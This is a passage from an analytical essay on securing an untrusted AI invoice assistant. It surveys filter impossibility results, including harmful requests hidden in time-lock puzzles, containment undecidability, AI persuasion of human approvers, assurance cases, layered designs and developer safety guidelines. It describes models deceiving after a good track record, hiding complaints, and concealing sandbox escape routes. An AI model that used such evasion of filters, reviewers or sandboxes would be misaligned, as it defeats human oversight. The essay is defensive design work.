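One of his remedies is masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into a channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill himself from a published price list. The invoice company can do the same with the notes that tell suppliers what a payment is for. If ordinary software writes each note from the purchase order, the assistant cannot influence the wording.

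The easier remedy is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. If the assistant can answer a supplier's question only with one of eight standard replies, each reply conveys at most three bits. A British sort code and account number have 14 digits in total, or about 47 bits, so the bank details of 400 suppliers come to about 18,600 bits. The assistant could in principle convey them all in 6,200 replies, which would take about six and a half weeks at 50,000 replies a year. One supplier's details would take only 16 replies, so a rate limit protects a large archive much better than a short secret.

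It also limits only how much information gets out, not how much harm the information does. Lampson treated bad work as a separate harm and saw no general technical solution to it except certifying the program. He took some comfort in incorrect outputs leaving the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. This is true of a wrong total on an invoice but less true of advice, because a director who has dropped a supplier on plausible grounds has little reason to review the decision.

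### What a filter outside the model can guarantee

Companies often put a second program between a model and its users to block harmful requests and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what such filters can do.

Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a long, fixed series of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. Nobody has proved that these puzzles are possible, but cryptographers have proposed several constructions that seem to work.

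The main theorem is about filters that read incoming requests and run much faster than the model they protect. It states that, for some models, there are sources of harmful requests whose output no such filter can distinguish from innocent requests. The harmful part is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. If the attacker and the model can share a secret key, or the model publishes a key for attackers to use, the result extends to filters with any practical running time.

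A second theorem, about output filters, is closer to the director's problem. For every model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof uses an artificial measure of harm, which assumes that something in the world opens the puzzle and reacts to its contents. But Ball and colleagues also give a more natural example, a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics.

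When outputs are free text and the harm is hard to judge, the theorems rule out a general proof that an efficient external filter will catch every harmful output from every policy in Π. They do not show that any model in use gets harmful outputs past such a filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the malicious model in the main theorem is a wrapper built for the purpose. They add that the time-lock version does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although someone would then have to show that the filter could be trusted.

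The theorems also do not rule out effective filters for narrow interfaces. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it is with an account number. Their proof about filtering requests needs innocent requests varied enough to hide a puzzle among them. Their proof about filtering outputs uses the same technique, and a short list of permitted answers would presumably be too small to hide one. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This seems right for guarantees about open-ended text, but too broad for an assistant that can only choose an order number.

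Ball and colleagues also criticise the plan to use Bengio's Scientist AI as a guardrail. If the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it watches, they see no reason to use the untrusted agent at all. One possible reason is that the guardrail needs much less power. A component that can only allow or block actions can do less damage than an equally intelligent one that can propose actions and carry them out. This does not answer their other point, that the guardrail may still miss some dangerous outputs.

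### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no single algorithm can contain a superintelligent machine in every case. They define containment as a control that stops a program whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Using the same kind of construction as Franco and Gershenson, they show that a control able to judge every program would solve the halting problem. They apply this result to a superintelligent machine by assuming that it could run any program.

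*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. It argues that engineers need to predict the behaviour of particular programs rather than every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build even a very capable system so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

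Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make a similar point and suggest two ways to build such systems. Engineers can combine components that they have proved to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. They can also run a "judge" program on each output and substitute a harmless default for any output it rejects. The model must always finish, because otherwise the judge might never receive an output to check. An agent that works in a loop therefore needs a forced stop. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is then to define the judge. For the supplier report, this means the company still has to define "misleading", the problem it started with.

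The definition of containment also explains why the theorem doesn't apply to the account list. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. The payment system isn't designed to allow every harmless transfer. It rejects all transfers to new suppliers, so it doesn't have to determine which are fraudulent.

Restricting a system enough to verify its safety makes it less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within the restrictions that formal verification needs. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that, under its strict mathematical definitions, a safe and trusted system must fail on some tasks that a person can easily and provably solve. Its examples come from program verification, planning, and finding routes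 through networks. The paper acknowledges that practical deployments could use looser definitions. An invoice assistant can fail on some unusual cases without much trouble, as long as it passes them to the clerk.

### The person who approves

When an output can't be judged by a rule, companies usually ask a person to review it. That person's judgement then becomes part of the trusted base, and the safety claim holds only if they read each request, have the information to judge it, and refuse when they should.

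Each of these can fail. Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention to each permission request as the number of requests grew. Over-reliance is harder to prevent than tiredness because it is partly reasonable. If the assistant's last thousand recommendations were good, the director has evidence that the next one will be good too, and checking it thoroughly seems like a waste of time. But that record does not rule out a policy that makes a thousand good recommendations before deceiving her once.

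She might also check carefully and still be persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers offered the more skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

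| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research, and a choice of issues | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
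| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its overall average. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no layperson or debater who was more persuasive than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when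 the partner made more inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of this shows that an invoice assistant would try to manipulate the director. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and the participants were survey volunteers discussing politics with a stranger. A director comparing an invoice with her own records is much harder to mislead. She is more vulnerable when deciding whether to drop a supplier, and expertise may protect her less than she expects. The AI's lead over human persuaders fell only from 7.0 to 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an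 issue. Since Π includes policies that argue as persuasively as possible for a harmful plan, the director's approval adds little to a bound that must hold for every policy, unless she can check the plan without relying on the argument.

### Shorter reports, independent records and delay

The company can make her job easier by restricting the form of the report. The assistant could fill in a supplier's name, a recommended action and the numbers of the relevant deliveries, while ordinary software adds the dates from the company's database. The assistant then can't invent a late delivery or write a persuasive covering letter. A form without free text also leaves it little room to pass on dangerous knowledge, but a laboratory that needs a research assistant to explain chemistry can't use such a form.

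The assistant can still mislead by choosing which deliveries to list. Software can remove that choice by showing every delivery from the past year beside the date of its order. The director would then see that each of the merchant's four late deliveries followed a late order. This works because somebody anticipated that order dates would matter. The company still has to assume that the assistant will mention relevant facts that nobody anticipated.

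If the report has to be free text, a shorter one is easier for the clerk to check. Suppose a report contains 37 factual claims, as many as the AI made in an average conversation, and that one of them is false and decisive. If the clerk checks five claims at random, she has a 14 per cent chance of checking the false one. With 12 claims in the report, her chance is 42 per cent, and with five she is certain to check it. Software should choose the sample after the assistant has finished writing, so that the assistant cannot know which claims she will check. But the sample can only catch false statements, and a report can mislead without containing any. A short report can also still be persuasive, since the AI in the experiments was about as persuasive as the coached debaters even at human length and speed.

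The clerk also needs sources that the assistant did not supply or select. She could look up the orders herself, or telephone the merchant on the number in the company's own files and ask for his side. Her opinion is more independent if she forms it before reading the report. Asking a second language model to criticise the report may be useful, but the company would then be assuming that the two models do not share a blind spot or a goal.

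Waiting may weaken the effect of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The company can't hold an invoice for that long, and the study did not measure the effect after one night. The better reason to wait is that new facts, such as a delivery or a complaint, may arrive before the director commits herself. Waiting protects her only if the harm becomes visible in time. An assistant could, for example, deliberately damage the company by recommending contracts whose costs appear in the third year.

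When the director can divide a decision, she can use the delay as a trial. Instead of dropping the merchant, she could move a tenth of his orders to the new supplier for three months and use the company's records to compare the two suppliers' prices and deliveries. If the advice was bad, she finds out and the company loses little. If it was good, she learns something about this supplier but not much about the assistant, because an assistant that gives good advice on small decisions and bad advice on large ones would do just as well in the trial.

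## Choosing an architecture by the premises it leaves

The finance director now has many protections to choose from, and each works only if certain assumptions hold. To compare the protections, she has to write those assumptions down. Engineers do this in an assurance case, often called a safety case when the subject is safety. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough.

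### Claims, evidence and premises

An assurance case divides one claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also lists the premises that the argument needs but does not prove. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend drawing the argument as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims and their supporting evidence.

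Suppose the director claims that no payment the assistant causes next year will go to an account nobody has approved. Her case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment the assistant can cause goes through the payment system | Network settings and connection tests | Nobody adds another route during the year |
| The payment system rejects accounts that are not on the list | Code review and tests, or a proof | The company is running the version that the reviewers read |
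| A person approved every account on the list | A log of changes to the list | She checked each account with the supplier, and nobody stole her login |

None of these premises is about the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe into four categories, the first being that the system is totally unable to cause one. The director's case is of this first kind, but concerns a much smaller harm. If the director also claimed that the assistant would notice bills for goods nobody ordered, the case would depend on a premise about the model's behaviour.

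Listing the premises in a table does not make them true. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to explain how the system works and how it fails, and to report test results.

### Marking the behavioural premises

The director can work through her case in five steps:

1. List the hazards, each as a definite event with a cost, such as paying the same bill twice.
2. Write out why each hazard will not happen, and mark every behavioural premise.
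3. Suppose that each marked premise is false. Work out what the company would lose and how soon somebody would notice.
4. If the loss is too large, redesign the system, narrow its use, gather evidence for the premise, or decline to deploy it.
5. After any change, start again, because the change may have added hazards.

The first step requires a system with a definite purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers who know the purpose can identify the possible harms, estimate their size, and work out how dependable the system must be. For a general assistant that does whatever its user asks, the list of hazards has no obvious end.

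Behavioural premises are easy to miss in the second step. A useful test is to imagine the model replaced by the most harmful program that could produce outputs of the same form. Any step that might then be false contains a behavioural premise. For example, "suppliers will complain within a month if we don't pay them" doesn't mention the assistant, but it depends on the assistant's behaviour if the assistant also answers the accounts mailbox. The assistant could tell each supplier that the money is on its way, and the director might never hear of the complaint.

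Redesign is usually the best response in the fourth step, because it can remove the premise. Evidence may be enough when each failure costs little and nobody is trying to cause it. Suppose each due date the assistant misreads costs £40 in late fees. About 3,000 faultless trials on representative invoices would give 95 per cent confidence that it misreads fewer than one date in 1,000. With 50,000 invoices a year, the expected late fees would then be under £2,000 a year. The same trials would be little help against a fraudster, whose invoices may not be representative.

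### Four designs for the invoice assistant

Suppose the company has £600,000 in the bank, can overdraw by £150,000, and receives about 137 invoices a day. A design's worst credible loss here is the most the company could lose if every behavioural premise were false and everything else worked.

In the first design, the assistant reads and sends mail and has the password to the bank account. Nobody has to write new software or check anything. The argument that the assistant will not pay a fraudster depends almost entirely on premises about its behaviour, namely that it ignores planted instructions, has no harmful goal, and reads invoices accurately. If these premises are false, the assistant can send £750,000 to anyone, along with every supplier's bank details.

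The second design adds human approval. The bank holds each transfer until the clerk releases it with her own login, which the assistant must not be able to use. Her 137 daily approvals would take more than four and a half hours at two minutes each but only 46 minutes at 20 seconds each, so she will be tempted to skim. She may approve bad requests that are frequent or persuasive, so the worst credible loss is still £750,000, though it is much less likely than in the first design. Her approval also doesn't stop the assistant from emailing confidential data.

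Human approval would suit a company with 300 invoices a year. The clerk could look up every order herself in about ten hours, without relying on anything the assistant wrote.

The third design separates reading from paying. It uses the same quarantined model and planning model that handled the malicious invoice, but neither can send mail. The payment system takes the account and amount from the order, pays only accounts on the approved list, and pays each order once. With a cap of 137 payments of up to £2,000 in any 24 hours, and reconciliation every 24 hours, the company could wrongly pay at most £274,000 before the clerk notices. The money would go to approved suppliers at agreed prices, so the company would probably recover much of it or receive the goods later. But the design still relies on the models not to request payment for goods that never arrive.

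In the fourth design, the model cannot request payments. For each invoice, it drafts an entry with an order number, an amount and a delivery number. Conventional software compares the entry with the purchase order and with the warehouse's record, which staff create by scanning goods as they arrive. If all three agree and the order is unpaid, the software pays the approved account on the date set by the order. Otherwise the invoice goes to the clerk.

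A wrong draft can then delay a payment but cannot make the software pay money the company does not owe. If the model produced nothing usable for a week and each late invoice cost £40, the 959 late invoices would cost about £38,000. The clerk should resolve mismatches using only the original invoice and the company's records. If she approved the model's corrections instead, the safety of those payments would again depend on the second design's premises. The software should also stop the model if the number of mismatches suddenly rises, because having too many to resolve could wear her down.

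| Design | Remaining behavioural premises | Other trusted parts | Worst credible loss | Work people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free agent | It resists planted instructions, has no harmful goal, reads accurately and keeps data private | The bank's software | £750,000, and all the data it can read | None |
| Free agent with approval | Its bad requests are rare and recognisable, and it keeps data private | The bank's approval step, the clerk, her login | £750,000, and all the data it can read | Approving 137 payments a day |
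| Separate reading and paying | It requests payment only for goods that have arrived | Isolation, payment system, account list, orders, reconciliation | £274,000, paid to approved suppliers | Approving suppliers, reconciling daily, paying bills over £2,000 |
| Drafting only | It drafts most entries correctly and on time | Isolation, matching software, account list, orders, delivery records | About £38,000 in late fees for each week of failure | Approving suppliers, scanning deliveries, resolving mismatches |

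The losses are ceilings, not forecasts. A good model in the first design might make fewer mistakes in a year than the clerk did. The ceilings also assume that the trusted parts work. A fault in the matching software could cost far more than £38,000, so the company should keep a payment cap in the fourth design as well.

For this company, the fourth design seems best. It relies on the model least, and people handle only the invoices that don't match. But it needs reliable delivery records. A company that mostly buys advertising or legal advice has no deliveries to scan, so its software could not tell whether a supplier had done the work. Such a company would probably have to use the third design with lower caps and have people pay the remaining invoices.

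### Safe AI or safe use of AI

The fourth design follows Winther and Fredriksen, who prefer safe use of AI to safe AI. They argue that requiring the AI itself to be safe means constraining it, which makes it less useful. If a separate system provides the safety, engineers can use the most capable AI available, even one that keeps learning while it works.

Engineers can add AI to an existing machine in two ways. If the machine already has an independent safety system, such as a reactor's automatic shutdown, the AI can take over ordinary control. Engineers then have to show that the AI and its monitor cannot interfere with the safety system. A badly behaved AI may trigger shutdowns too often, which makes the machine unreliable but not unsafe. If the machine has no such system, engineers need a Simplex arrangement with the old controller as the backup. The safety case then also has to show that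 neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The matching software serves as the independent safety system in the fourth design. The company therefore has to show that the model cannot edit orders or delivery records and cannot overwhelm the clerk.

Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to machines and industrial processes and leave out how people interact with AI. They also suggest that lidar or radar with simple rules can handle collision avoidance in cars, which is optimistic for city traffic.

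Bloomfield and Rushby extend the argument to language models but concede that it gets harder. For general agents that do any work a person could do at a computer, correct behaviour is not easy to specify or check. They expect the checking to need more AI, and want the AI checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this reliability would usually involve premises about the checkers' behaviour. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models intractable and want engineers to stop trying.

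The opposing view starts from the same difficulty, that a programming agent restricted until its dispositions no longer matter can't do most of its job. On this view, safety has to depend partly on those dispositions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's practice in similar terms, with alignment and system-level controls becoming increasingly important as models gain broader access.

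This is a good argument that useful general agents need good dispositions, but it provides no evidence that these agents have such dispositions. The advice to stop aligning models also seems wrong, because a well-behaved model makes accidents less likely when some other premise is false. A company can use both approaches by choosing between them for each hazard. It can rely on the model's dispositions where it could absorb the loss if they failed, and insist on limits outside the model where it could not. This will mean denying some general agents access that would make them more useful.

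### Probabilistic contracts

A position paper from May 2026 proposes to put numbers on the combined protections. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms and bring them water if needed. It passes through three layers of checks:

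- Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions, the rules and ethical limits.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the robot's approved domain. If one room is closed for a clinical procedure, it blocks that visit.
- The functional layer watches the robot's movements, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

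Each layer has a probabilistic contract, which states that if some assumption is true, the layer's guarantee holds with at least a given probability. One layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If engineers also know how likely each guarantee is to hold when the earlier ones do, they can calculate the probability exactly:

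P(safe) = p_U × p_(O given U) × p_(F given O and U)

For example, if the three probabilities are 99, 99.5 and 99.9 per cent, the first formula gives at least 98.4 per cent. If that applied to each of 50,000 payments a year, up to 800 of them could be unsafe on average.

Here "safe" means that all three guarantees hold, so the system is safe more often if failures coincide. If each layer fails 1 per cent of the time, the system is safe 97 per cent of the time when no two layers ever fail together, and 99 per cent of the time when all three always do. Shared failures have the opposite effect on redundant checks, because when either of two checks can stop a bad payment, the payment gets through only if both fail.

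Bensalem and colleagues also give an intermediate formula, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the first bound. They present it as a lower bound, but it can be too high because it does not subtract the probability that all three layers fail at once. In the example where all three always fail together, it gives 97 + 3 = 100 per cent, while the true figure is 99. The mistake matters because layers that use the same language model are likely to fail together.

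Estimating the probabilities is a larger problem, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods for independent trials do not apply. Engineers must also remeasure the probabilities whenever they change the model. In the formal safety claim, a probability measured from a model's past runs restricts Π to policies that behave like the ones in those runs.

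The case for three layers is also stronger for safety in general than for any one hazard. To prevent payments to unapproved accounts, the payment system needs only the account number and the list of approved accounts, and it has both when a request arrives. This check works even if an earlier layer misreads the director's intentions. The company would do better to write a separate claim for each hazard than to combine the hazards into one probability that the assistant is "safe".

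### What practitioners and developers rely on

Some organisations already work as if their models were untrusted. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, report on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and government. They found four ways of establishing trust, and many organisations used several at once:

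- Operational trust comes from measuring results in use.
- Engineering trust comes from staged tests, risk analysis and quality checks.
- Statistical trust accepts some variation, and staff watch for results that drift outside agreed limits.
- Containment-based trust treats the model as untrusted and relies on the systems around it.

The clearest example of containment came from a national digital service, whose engineers mask personal data before passing it to a language model. As long as the masking works, the model cannot reveal the masked data, however it behaves. Bosch and colleagues also count as containment a telecoms architect's rule that separate AI systems should write a program and its guardrails. The rule is sensible, but it still depends on the behavioural premise that the two systems will not miss the same problems.

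According to Bosch and colleagues, the main drawback of containment is its cost, since it can require duplicate models, segregated data and more complicated infrastructure. Other fields do not have a finished method either. A software architect for driver-assistance systems, where the target is one failure in 10^8 hours, told interviewers that "we don't have trustworthiness at all" except for very limited uses. The interviews concern AI in software engineering and record what people say they do, without measuring whether it works.

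AI developers have also begun to talk about safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the most capable models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

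The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover containment, monitoring and alignment training. For containment, developers should strengthen sandboxes and have partly trained models attack them. For monitoring, they should run live checks that can automatically pause a training run, and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. For alignment, they should remove flawed training tasks and avoid rewarding cheating. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

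The containment measures need no premise about the model's behaviour if the isolation is complete. Monitoring works only if misbehaviour becomes visible in the model's actions or written reasoning before it does harm. The guidelines are meant to protect this premise by hiding the written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach models to make their reasoning look acceptable. Alignment training is useful only if the model keeps behaving well in new situations.

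The September guidelines do not cover deployment. In November, OpenAI said it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people use the model for real work. It now believes developers should train their most capable models without live internet access. It also says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It monitors models in most deployments, including all internal ones that use tools.

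This order makes practical sense, because a model can be trained without internet access but often needs it to work as an assistant. But the safety case then relies more on behavioural premises as the model gains access to more things it could damage. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so the strength of the whole case depends on how well the reviewers can answer the open behavioural questions.

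Even evidence that containment works can depend on a premise about model behaviour. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet and contact agents they should be isolated from. Engineers can close any gap the models exploit, but failed attempts are reassuring only if the models tried as hard as they could and did not conceal a route they had found. Adding human attackers and models from other developers would make that premise matter less, because a gap would then stay hidden only if all of them missed or concealed it.
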